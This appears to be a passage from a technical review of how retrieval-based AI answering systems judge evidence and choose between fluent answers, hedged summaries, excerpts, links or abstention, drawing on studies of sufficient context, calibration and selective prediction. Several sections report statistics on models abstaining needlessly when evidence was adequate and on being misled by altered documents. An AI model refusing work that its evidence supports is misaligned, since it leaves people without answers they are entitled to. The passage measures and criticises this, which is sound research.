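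Reviewers who use a method other than meta-analysis should tell readers what they did. *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews* is a guideline for reporting the methods and results of reviews in which meta-analysis is impossible or inappropriate. McKenzie and Brennan likewise want reviewers to name their method rather than write only that they did a "narrative synthesis". The two documents differ somewhat on studies that vary widely in design or treatment. SWiM accepts this variation as a reason to use another method, while McKenzie and Brennan argue that the same objection applies to the other methods too. Their argument also applies to AI systems, since a loose prose summary of sources that are too different to average is no safer than a numerical average.

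### Four faults in retrieved evidence

Medical reviewers start from a thorough search, while an answering system starts from whatever its search returned, which can fall short in four ways. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) use the example in *CLADE* of asking which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The answer in their database is familial hyperlipidemia, a specific inherited form of high blood fats.

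| Fault | What the search returns | What a system needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | A page about lovastatin with no disease on it | The question and the page |
| Too coarse | A page that gives only "hyperlipidemia", the broader family | Knowledge that the family has several members |
| Conflicting evidence | Two pages that give different diseases | Both pages, and a comparison of them |
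| Unreliable evidence | One clear page that gives the wrong disease | Information from outside the page |

Each fault in the evidence calls for a different response. If evidence is missing, the system may find it by searching more. A page that gives only general information supports a general answer. When pages conflict, the system should summarize the disagreement or show excerpts from both sides. Unreliable evidence is the hardest to handle because an unreliable page looks just like a good one.

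The faults correspond only loosely to GRADE's five reasons. Inconsistency is a kind of conflict, while bias within studies and selective publication make evidence unreliable. Indirect evidence is like a coarse page, accurate but about a slightly different question. Imprecision means there is some evidence, but not enough.

### Right source, faithful wording

An answer drawn from a source is right if the source is right and the system renders it faithfully. Let *s* be the chance that the source is right and *f* the chance that the system then renders it faithfully. Leaving aside lucky cases in which a garbled version of a false source turns out true,

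P(answer is right) = *s* × *f*

With invented values of 0.95 for the source (*s*) and 0.90 for the rendering (*f*), the answer is right 85.5% of the time, since 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Quotation might raise *f* to 0.99, because some quotations still mislead out of context, and the answer would then be right about 94% of the time. But even a perfect rendering can't raise *s* × *f* above *s*. If the sources are right only 60% of the time, quotation raises accuracy from 54% to just over 59%.

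Quotation improves accuracy most when the sources are good. It can still be better than paraphrase for weak sources, because it shows readers whose claim it is and what to check. Questions that combine several sources are harder to answer correctly. If an answer needs three facts from independent sources, each right 95% of the time, the chance that all three are right is about 86%, before counting any errors the system makes in restating them.

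### Does the text contain an answer?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied mainly the first of these faults in *Sufficient Context*. They wanted to know whether retrieval-augmented systems go wrong because the search fails or because the model misuses what the search found. To separate the two, they needed a test of the retrieved text that did not depend on already knowing the right answer. Their definition is:

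Retrieved text is sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given that text.

"Plausible" means the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The text must also answer the question conclusively. If someone asks what country Ali lives in and the text puts Ali in Paris, the context is insufficient because Texas also has a Paris. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The system may combine facts from the text but may not invent links between them. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient.

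The definition therefore groups missing, coarse and conflicting evidence together as insufficient. Unreliable evidence can still count as sufficient, because the label shows only whether the text clearly gives an answer, not whether that answer is true. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a live system has no answer key to check against.

To test whether a model could apply the definition, the researchers labeled 115 difficult examples by hand. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. Without the worked example it agreed with 87%, and a smaller model called FLAMe agreed with 88%. Because the sample was small, the true accuracy behind the 93% figure could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Checking whether the text contained the known correct answer matched 81% of the labels, but a live system can't do this because it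 doesn't have the correct answer.

Joren and colleagues then used the automatic rater on three sets of questions. One set has questions whose answers change over time, and the questions in the other two mostly require several facts. In MuSiQue, one of those two, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context, even though the dataset supplies its own passages. Retrieval made the models, which were from 2024, more accurate, but it also made them abstain less often. Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all of them. With documents, those figures fell to 52% and 18.6%.

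When the context was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, but they still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right. For others, the context supplied part of the answer and the model's training supplied the rest, or the training alone was enough. The rater also made some mistakes. A system that always abstained when the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

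Joren and colleagues combined two signals instead:

1. The model gives its answer and an estimate of the chance that it is correct.
2. FLAMe labels the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient. The researchers used FLAMe here because it is cheaper to run than Gemini.
3. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past examples, turns the two signals into a score for the chance of error.
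4. The system answers if the score is good enough and otherwise abstains. The developer sets the threshold, stricter for medicine than for creative work.

Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence usually worked better than using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that require combining facts, Gemini's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by more than five points when it answered about 70% of the set. The smaller Gemma model gained over ten points when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time overall, the fitted formula gave the sufficiency label no weight.

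FLAMe, the cheaper rater, could miss conflicts in the evidence. It can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers split the text into pieces and labeled the whole sufficient if any piece was. Two pieces that contradict each other could each look sufficient alone. The researchers also suggested replacing the yes-or-no label with a score, which would be more useful for choosing among four answer forms than for choosing between answering and refusing.

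### When the text is nearly specific enough

Rayeed and colleagues argue that coarse evidence deserves its own category because, unlike missing evidence, it encourages models to guess. They also found that coarse text is common. When they checked Wikipedia articles and research abstracts for 3,444 known facts linking drugs to diseases, the text gave the exact disease for 22.5%, only a broader family for 13.3%, and neither for 64.2%.

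For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions. Each offered five diseases, most of them closely related, and the option "Not enough information to tell". Three small open models (Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Granite 3.1 8B) answered with and without a page about the drug. Some questions are harder than others, so the researchers measured how much the page changed each model's behavior on the same question. They also dropped questions whose wrong options were too easy to rule out.

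Pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, compared with 14.7 for pages that gave only the family. The models therefore answered 13.8 points more often with family-only pages, and slightly more than half of those extra answers were wrong (7.7 points wrong, 6.1 right). When the models answered, they were right 84–95% of the time with a page that gave the exact disease, but only 45–59% of the time with a family-only page.

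The effect was 22.1 points for OLMo 2 and 18.2 for Granite, but only 1.1 for Qwen2.5 7B, which is indistinguishable from zero. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it kept the question the same and changed only the page. The researchers took 130 pages that named the exact disease. In one version they replaced that name with the name of its disease family, and in another they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Abstention was 17.4 points lower with the family name than with the deletion, and all three models showed the effect. For Qwen2.5 7B, abstention was 70.0% with the deletion and 43.8% with the family name.

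One question was what the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats. The page mentioned only pneumonia, but the recorded answer was pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Klebsiella*. Instead of abstaining, all five models in the wider test picked some kind of bacterial pneumonia, with confidence as high as 1.00.

Rayeed and colleagues tried three easy remedies:

- Filtering by confidence worked poorly, because wrong guesses from family-only pages were often very confident.
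- A 14-billion-parameter model was right 58.4% of the time when it answered from a family-only page, no better than the 59.4% of its 7-billion-parameter relative.
- An instruction to abstain when the page gave only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on family-only pages. But it also raised it by 9.1 points on pages that gave the exact disease, which is needless fallback.

The results carried over to ecology. The researchers wrote 900 questions about which species eat, pollinate or live on one another. Pages that gave neither the species nor its wider group raised abstention by 12.1 points. Pages that gave only a genus or family lowered it by 2.3 points, and most of the extra answers were wrong.

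The multiple-choice format may make the problem look harder to fix than it is. None of the options let a model answer "hyperlipidemia, but the page does not show which kind", which is the best answer the evidence supports. In a smaller test without options, when the page named only the disease family, no model gave the exact disease, but 17.5–45.0% of the answers gave the family. A system can fall back on naming the family, as long as it makes clear that the answer is incomplete. The models were also small and from 2024, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown.

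The researchers also tried to recover the exact answer from an ontology, a structured catalogue of diseases and their subtypes. If the system knew the right disease family, the catalogue produced a list, typically of 14 candidates, that included the answer 98.5% of the time. Finding the right family was hard because a page about a drug also mentions side effects and other conditions. When a model chose the family, the best method found the exact disease for only 26.8% of the facts. Rayeed and colleagues recommend giving the whole list when no candidate is clearly best, which is more useful than refusing to answer, though less informative than a fluent answer.

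### Does confidence follow the evidence?

Like the family-only pages, other relevant but incomplete text can make a model more confident than it should be. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) measured this in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* by giving models the same question with different subsets of the evidence, which they call evidence states. For each state, they compared the model's confidence with its accuracy, measured as the number of correct answers in ten attempts. By this approach, a passage can be sufficient for one model but not for another.

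Some of the questions came from MuSiQue and had three steps, each depending on the previous answer. Whenever the model received evidence, it got three paragraphs, with irrelevant ones replacing any missing useful ones, so the amount of text didn't indicate how much of it was useful. When the model had the first two useful paragraphs but not the last, its average confidence that it could answer was 0.71, but its success rate was 0.06. Its confidence rose with each useful paragraph, even though the questions were practically unanswerable without the last one.

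Ordinary calibration does not rule this out, since a model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't follow changes in the evidence for a question. Li and colleagues therefore require that when the evidence changes, confidence changes by as much as the success rate does.

Their method, SuffiCE, trains for this. Before answering, the model must choose between answering and seeking more information, and the probability it assigns to answering is used as its confidence. Training moves that probability toward the model's measured success rate with the evidence it has. On the chain questions, when the last paragraph was missing, training lowered the model's confidence from 0.71 to 0.16. Across four models and three sets of questions, two of them on medical diagnosis, training reduced the average squared error in confidence by 20–60%.

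In one medical case, a two-day-old boy had a blocked bowel. An X-ray showed the blockage, but only a biopsy could confirm the cause, Hirschsprung disease. Given the boy's history and the X-ray, the model was right in four of ten attempts, and its confidence was 0.99 before training and 0.51 after. With the biopsy added, the model was right every time, and its confidence after training rose to 0.97. With the history alone, its confidence after training was still too high (0.50, against a success rate of 0.20), but a sensible threshold would have made the system wait for the biopsy.

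One model can judge the evidence while another writes the answer. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the successes and failures of the larger Kimi K2.6 and predicted them at least as accurately as Kimi's own trained estimate did. A developer could therefore add such a judge without retraining the model that writes the answers. But SuffiCE's training evidence was incomplete or irrelevant, not false, so the results do not show whether SuffiCE would become less confident when a source is wrong.

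### Conflicting and false sources

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how a model responds to false evidence in *RAG-Stress*. They took questions that the model answered correctly without documents, then gave it a passage with one statement changed to support a particular wrong answer. The misleading rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to that wrong answer. For one question, the correct answer was the video game series Tomb Raider, and the altered passage supported Uncharted.

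Each model was tested with two different instructions. One told it to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The other let it rely on its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with it. The table shows the average results for one set of trivia questions.

| Systems | Misled when told to trust documents | Misled when allowed to disagree | Accuracy with unaltered documents (trust / disagree) |
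|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90.2% / 90.3% |
| Four open models with 7–9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% | 79.0% / 78.5% |
| Four models trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% | 83.2% / 83.3% |

Developers often tell a system to stick to its sources to prevent hallucination. In this experiment, the strict instruction made the models follow a false passage more closely and did not improve their average accuracy when the passage was true. On average, a false statement misled the models more often near the end of the passage than at the beginning or in the middle. The models trained to search were the most easily misled, but they also differ from the others in other ways, so their training may not be the cause.

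Letting models overrule their documents is not a general solution. Zhou and colleagues measured the misleading rate only on questions the models could already answer, but people often use retrieval because the model's knowledge is missing or out of date. In a separate check, the strict instruction made two small models adopt false answers more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 points, but the data were too uncertain to show whether it also helped the models use true documents to correct their mistakes.

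A contradiction between a document and the model's unaided answer is at least a warning. A system could answer once with the documents and once without, and give only a hedged summary or excerpts if the answers differ. This would catch some false passages, but it would also flag correct news that is more recent than the model's training data. It would not help when the training data did not cover the subject.

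To detect a conflict between two sources, a system has to retrieve both and compare their results rather than their stated conclusions. Suppose one trial finds a risk ratio of 0.70, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.98, and another finds 0.75, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.25. The first abstract will probably report a benefit and the second no significant effect. A system that compares these conclusions would report a conflict, even though the estimates are nearly the same and the intervals overlap heavily. GRADE reviewers judge inconsistency by how similar the estimates are and how much the intervals overlap, along with statistical measures of variation.

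Agreement among sources can also mislead, because ten web pages that repeat one study may look like ten sources in a search index. McKenzie and Brennan allow each study to contribute only one result for an outcome, and a system that counts sources needs the same rule.

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that labels another system's medical answers safe or unsafe. It labels an answer safe only if the available information supports that judgment, and unsafe if missing or conflicting information leaves a serious safety concern open. This rule is reasonable for blocking dangerous advice, but the label alone is a poor guide to what to show instead, since a system may need to search again if evidence is missing or summarize both sides if it conflicts. The model also gives a written reason for its label, which could help a system choose.

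Judging whether a source is reliable takes information from outside it, such as how the researchers ran a study or whether other trials went unpublished. In medicine, reviewers have often done this work already. Cochrane's summary tables give a GRADE rating for each main outcome and explain any rating below high, so a system can retrieve the rating instead of producing one. It must still check that the rating or recommendation applies to the person asking. The MedGuard report describes an answer that cited real American guidance on statins for a patient whose LDL cholesterol was 195 mg/dL, although that guidance excludes people with levels above 190. The cited source did not support the treatment, though the treatment may well have been right for the patient.

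## When should a system step down from a full answer?

A system that can estimate how likely its answer is to be right can choose a form of answer by comparing the expected gains and losses of each. C. K. Chow worked out the simplest case in 1970, for machines that classify inputs and can leave doubtful ones to a person. The same reasoning extends to four forms of answer. The arithmetic is easy, but a poor estimate can lead the system to choose the wrong form.

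### Chow's rule

Suppose a system can either answer a question or withhold its answer. A right answer costs nothing and a wrong one costs 1. Withholding costs *c*, a number between 0 and 1, because someone then has to find the answer another way. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, then

expected cost of answering = 1 − *p*

cost of withholding = *c*

Suppose a wrong answer does 1 unit of harm, withholding does *c* units, and the system's answer is right with probability *p*. Answering then does 1 − *p* units of harm on average, so the system should answer when 1 − *p* < *c* and otherwise withhold. This is Chow's rule. If withholding does a tenth as much harm as a wrong answer, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

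The rule also applies when some errors are more serious than others. In the general form given in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), the system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and withholds it if that loss is greater than the loss assigned to withholding. The loss assigned to withholding can also differ from one question to the next, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, withholding is worse for a reader who has no doctor or librarian to ask.

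Researchers who study language models often write the rule with rewards. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and withholding earns 0, answering pays when

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 0.50, a penalty of 9 gives 0.90, and a penalty of 99 gives 0.99.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is guaranteed to be the best possible only if the estimated probability *p* is accurate, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. By the same logic, an answering system that is overconfident about drug doses but not about side effects needs a stricter threshold for doses.

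### From two choices to four forms

To extend the rule, let *p* be the chance that the system's conclusion would be right, and give each form of answer a score for when the conclusion is right and a score for when it is wrong. The scores below are invented. They assume that a fuller form helps more when the conclusion is right and harms more when it is wrong. Links score the same either way because they state no conclusion.

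| Answer form | Payoff if right | Payoff if wrong | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent answer | +10 | −30 | 40*p* − 30 |
| Hedged summary | +8 | −12 | 20*p* − 12 |
| Quoted excerpts | +5 | −2 | 7*p* − 2 |
| Links only | +1 | +1 | 1 |

The best form changes where the expected payoffs of two neighboring forms are equal:

- Links and excerpts: 7*p* − 2 = 1, so *p* = 3/7, or about 0.43.
- Excerpts and hedged summary: 20*p* − 12 = 7*p* − 2, so *p* = 10/13, or about 0.77.
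- Hedged summary and fluent answer: 40*p* − 30 = 20*p* − 12, so *p* = 18/20, or 0.90.

Each of these applies Chow's rule to two neighboring forms. The threshold is the extra loss from the fuller form if the conclusion is wrong, divided by the sum of that loss and the extra gain if it is right. A fluent answer loses 18 points more than a hedged summary when wrong and gains 2 more when right, so the threshold is 18/(18 + 2), or 0.9.

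Adding the two middle forms reduces both unsafe synthesis and needless fallback. A system that could give only fluent answers or links would switch between them at *p* = 0.775, where each scores 1 point. A hedged summary scores 3.5 at that probability. With all four forms available, the system gives a fluent answer only when *p* is at least 0.90, and it offers something more useful than links once *p* reaches 0.43.

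Errors might do three times as much harm if the question is about medicine instead of cooking. The three penalties would then become 90, 36 and 6, and the best form would change at 0.64, 0.91 and 0.96.

| Chance of being right | Fluent | Hedged | Quoted | Links | Best form | Best form with penalties tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −18.0 | −6.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Links | Links |
| 0.60 | −6.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Quoted | Links |
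| 0.85 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.95 | 1.0 | Hedged | Quoted |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 4.65 | 1.0 | Fluent | Hedged |

Equally good evidence can justify different forms of answer, depending on how harmful an error would be. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right, the system should state it fluently when little is at stake, but give only a hedged summary when an error would be three times as harmful.

The system also needs a more accurate estimate when the stakes are higher, because the upper thresholds move closer together. With tripled penalties, a hedged summary is best only when the chance is between 0.91 and 0.96. If the true chance is 0.90 but the system estimates 0.97, it gives a fluent answer with an expected payoff of 0, compared with 3.9 for excerpts.

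A hedged summary is worth offering only if enough readers notice the hedge, which experiments can measure. Suppose many people overlook it, so that the penalty for a wrong hedged summary is 20 points instead of 12, while the other penalties keep their original values. The expected payoff of a hedged summary becomes 28*p* − 20. It now beats excerpts only when *p* is above 0.86 and beats a fluent answer only when *p* is below 0.83, so it is never the best choice. The system should switch directly from excerpts to a fluent answer at about 0.85. Fluent answers then become the best choice between 0.85 and 0.90, where a hedge that readers noticed would have been safer.

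A single probability doesn't fully describe the evidence. Two good trials that conflict and having no trials might both give *p* = 0.5, but excerpts are much more informative when there are trials to quote. A developer would need different payoffs for the two situations.

### Coverage and risk

Payoffs are hard to choose in practice. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. It is hard to weigh an unnecessary handover against a mistake. Many researchers avoid the problem by reporting how often a system answers and how often those answers are wrong. Selective prediction means letting a system withhold its least certain answers and judging it by these two numbers.

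El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective system as a pair of functions. One, *f*, produces an answer for each input *x*. The other, *g*, is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it withholds it. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

risk = E[ℓ × *g*(*x*)] / coverage

where E means the average over all inputs. For a finite test, coverage is the number of questions answered divided by the number asked, and risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions answered. A system that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 8 of those wrong has 80% coverage and 10% risk.

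Moving the confidence threshold changes both numbers. The risk–coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes the curve. To compute the area for *N* questions, sort the answers from most to least confident, let *R_k* be the error rate among the first *k*, and take the average:

AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R_N*) / *N*

A smaller area is better. Suppose a system gives five answers which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates for the top one, two, three, four and five answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the area is their average, about 0.20. It would be 0.13 if both wrong answers came last and 0.71 if both came first. The system gets three of five answers right in every case, and only the ranking differs. A stricter threshold can also raise the risk. In the first ordering, cutting from four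 answers to three raises it from 25% to 33%.

Franc and colleagues note that the area under the risk-coverage curve equals the expected risk if someone picks the coverage at random. A developer who needs 90% coverage should look at that point on the curve, since a system with a smaller area can still have a higher risk there. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this kind of risk is unsuitable for averaging over thresholds. According to the same paper, a common correction that subtracts the area of a perfect ranking fails to remove the effect of overall accuracy.

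A developer can set the threshold by fixing a penalty for withholding, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, differing only in the value of the threshold. The system answers when the expected loss is below the threshold and withholds when it is above.

A maximum risk limits the average error rate, so it can still allow individual answers with a higher chance of error. Suppose half of a system's answers have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other half have a 19% chance. The average is 10%, so the system may give them all under a 10% limit. But under the original payoffs in the four-form example, a fluent answer is best only when its own chance of error is below 10%, so the system should step down from the answers with a 19% chance. In a safety setting, a rule for each answer protects readers better than a limit on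 the average.

### Where the probability comes from

A system can't observe *p*, so it uses a confidence estimator, which gives each answer a score meant to track its chance of being right. The method that takes the least computation is stated confidence, where the system asks the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the number can be far too high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 0.91, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.84. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the words "True" and "False".

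Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this idea. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as one answer, and then computes

*H* = −Σ *q_c* ln *q_c*

where *q_c* is the share of samples in group *c*. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. Eight with one meaning and two with another give 0.50, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A higher value means less confidence.

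A developer with access to the model's internals can also use a probe, a simple formula that predicts whether an answer is right. While a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. The developer fits the formula to these lists, using answers already graded right or wrong. A probe adds almost no computation per answer, but it needs graded examples, and companies often do not give outsiders access to a model's internals.

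*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several uncertainty estimators on three small open models and three sets of factual questions. When each estimator was set to withhold the same number of answers, the share of withheld answers that were wrong averaged 59.5% for the probability the model gave to its own words, 74.8% for P(True) and 84.6% for semantic entropy. For one model on trivia questions, word probability did little better than withholding at random, since 44% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with about 40% of all the model's answers.

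These signals do not rank in the same order everywhere. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested how well such signals identify the math problems a small model can solve. On a score where 1 is perfect, agreement among five samples reached 0.78, the probability of the least likely word 0.76, and semantic entropy 0.75. The word probability needs only one answer instead of five.

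Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that agreement checks can miss an error the model makes every time. This matters a great deal for systems that answer from documents, because if the search returns one clear but false page, all ten samples may repeat its mistake. The score then measures only how consistently the model reads the page, while *p* should also include the chance that the page is wrong. A formula fitted to graded answers can combine several signals, including the sufficient-context label that Joren and colleagues used, but it can account for bad sources only if the graded examples include some.

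Most of these scores are not probabilities. A semantic entropy of 0.50 does not mean a 50% chance of anything. To convert a score *z* into a probability, Terven and colleagues fitted the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*z* + β))

Fitting α and β to the results of 500 graded trivia questions left the ranking of the answers the same but reduced the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.314 to 0.189. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the system answered an average of 71.0% of questions before the correction and got 35.7% of those wrong. After the correction, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong.

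Whether the scores need to be calibrated depends on how the developer sets the threshold. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, point out that selective prediction needs scores that rank answers well, not calibrated ones. If every right answer scores 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50, a threshold between them separates the two perfectly, although the scores are badly calibrated. But a developer can't find that threshold from payoffs alone. The cutoffs of 0.43, 0.77 and 0.90 in the four-form example make sense only if the scores are calibrated, so that an answer scored 0.90 is right about 90% of the time.

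### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

If the scores only rank the answers, a developer can find the threshold by testing. The obvious method is to try several on held-out questions (ones that nobody used to build the system) and keep the one that answers most while staying under the error limit. But a threshold chosen this way may have met the limit by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that allows for this:

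1. Choose a risk limit, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance δ that the procedure will fail, such as 5%.
2. Fix a list of *K* candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. Run the system on the held-out questions, and record each answer's score and whether it was right.
4. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them. Then compute an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with probability 1 − δ/*K*.
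5. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, choose the one that accepts the most answers. If there are none, report that the limit is unattainable.

With probability at least 1 − δ, any threshold the procedure returns keeps the true error rate within the limit. The procedure must divide δ by *K* because each extra threshold is another chance for a lucky result. The paper's pseudocode leaves out this division and takes its thresholds from the held-out scores, so a developer who copies it does not get the guarantee that Dong and Shinnou prove.

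The number of questions needed depends on the choice of bound. If the system accepts *n* held-out answers and all are right, the exact bound *b* for a single threshold solves

(1 − *b*)^*n* = δ

For a limit of 1% and δ = 5%, this requires 299 accepted answers without an error for one threshold, or 528 for ten candidate thresholds. Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula, requires about 15,000 for one threshold. Any errors in the sample increase these numbers. A hospital with a few hundred graded questions can't certify a very low error rate, however good its system is.

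Geifman and El-Yaniv used the exact bound in an earlier version of this method, for programs that classify images. Their network was wrong on about 6.5% of a standard set of small photographs. When they asked for a 99.9% chance of keeping the risk at or below 1%, the method found a threshold that accepted 78.6% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.92% among those images. Allowing a risk of 2% raised the share of images accepted to 84.7%.

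Requiring a system to make no errors can prevent it from answering anything. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for a common family of classifiers and some distributions of inputs, any system that guarantees zero risk must reject every input. This holds even when the data contain no noise and a perfect classifier exists.

If a system cannot meet the limit, it can give excerpts or links instead of refusing, because the limit applies only to fuller answers. A developer can also run the procedure separately for fluent answers and hedged summaries, with a stricter limit for fluent answers. These guarantees apply to whole answers, though related methods give them for single claims.

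The guarantee assumes that the new questions and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that only chance decides which question ends up in which set. This assumption often fails after launch. People may start asking about a new drug, the search index may add a website full of errors, or a model update may change what a given score means. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all questions, so a system with 2% risk overall could still have 30% risk on questions about a rare disease.

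An experiment by Terven and colleagues illustrates the damage, although their calibration came with no formal guarantee. They calibrated a system on trivia questions and then, without refitting it, tested it on questions people had typed into Google. The system was supposed to answer only when its chance of being right was above 65%, so fewer than 35% of its answers should have been wrong.

| Method, at a threshold of 0.65 | Trivia: coverage | Trivia: risk | Google questions: coverage | Google questions: risk |
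|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own P(True), calibrated | 40.2% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 63.2% |
| Separate trained selector, calibrated | about 41% | 16.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |

On the Google questions, both methods scored worse than a system that never answered. The automatic grading rejected some right answers because of their unexpected wording. After the researchers corrected the grades for part of the sample by hand, the selector still showed no clear advantage over never answering.

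### Should the model learn to abstain?

With a threshold, the model writes an answer and a separate program shows or withholds it. The alternative is to train the model itself to abstain. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, trains a model on answers that end with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model answered the question correctly before this training. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A right answer gets +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention usually 0. UCPO is similar but adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds.

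Comparing the two approaches is harder than it looks. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model gives fewer wrong answers and the other gives more right ones, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing when to abstain. The researchers therefore compared methods at the same coverage and split the risk into parts:

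risk = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *D*

Here *c* is the coverage and *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. Answering ability, *A*, is the number of wrong answers that training made right, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, *D*, is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

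For one small Qwen model on trivia questions, TruthRL answered 72.7% of questions. The first term was 54.7%, and the two methods compared as follows:

TruthRL: 54.7% − 6.1% − 32.4% = 16.2%

Semantic-entropy threshold on the original model: 54.7% − 0 − 32.6% = 22.1%

The semantic entropy threshold was slightly better at picking which answers to withhold, but TruthRL had the lower risk because training had improved its answers. The same held on average across the nine combinations of model and question set, where *D* was 84.6% for semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL.

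This suggested a simple alternative, which Zhang and colleagues call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). They trained the model only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and then used a threshold outside the model to select which answers to give. The table gives the average risk when each alternative answers as many questions as the trained method does.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Semantic-entropy threshold, original model | TAPS with a probe |
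|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but its advantage over TruthRL is less certain. Across three versions of TruthRL, TAPS with a probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was ahead by about 5 points, while on the other two models it was slightly behind. Training for accuracy often made the model's confidence signals less reliable, so the researchers had to refit the probe afterward. The models were small and answered short factual questions without documents, so nobody yet knows whether the result holds for retrieval.

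The stronger argument for an outside threshold is that a developer can change it. Zhang and colleagues tried to control TruthRL's coverage by retraining it with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, but coverage moved by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. When the abstention reward was −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the model they tested answered almost everything. Raising the reward to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases had little consistent effect. Adding an outside threshold to a model trained to abstain can only withhold more answers, since it can't recover an answer the model never wrote.

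Keeping a draft answer and a score matters even more when a system chooses among four forms of response, because it can compare the score with three cutoffs. A developer can then raise all three cutoffs for medical questions without retraining the model. A model that has learned to write "I don't know" provides neither a draft to hedge nor a score for choosing between excerpts and links.

Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge a fixed model's answers, and it also outperformed that model's calibrated P(True) score. Averaged over two thresholds on trivia questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Their attempts to teach abstention by reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across repeated runs, although they used far less training than TruthRL's developers.

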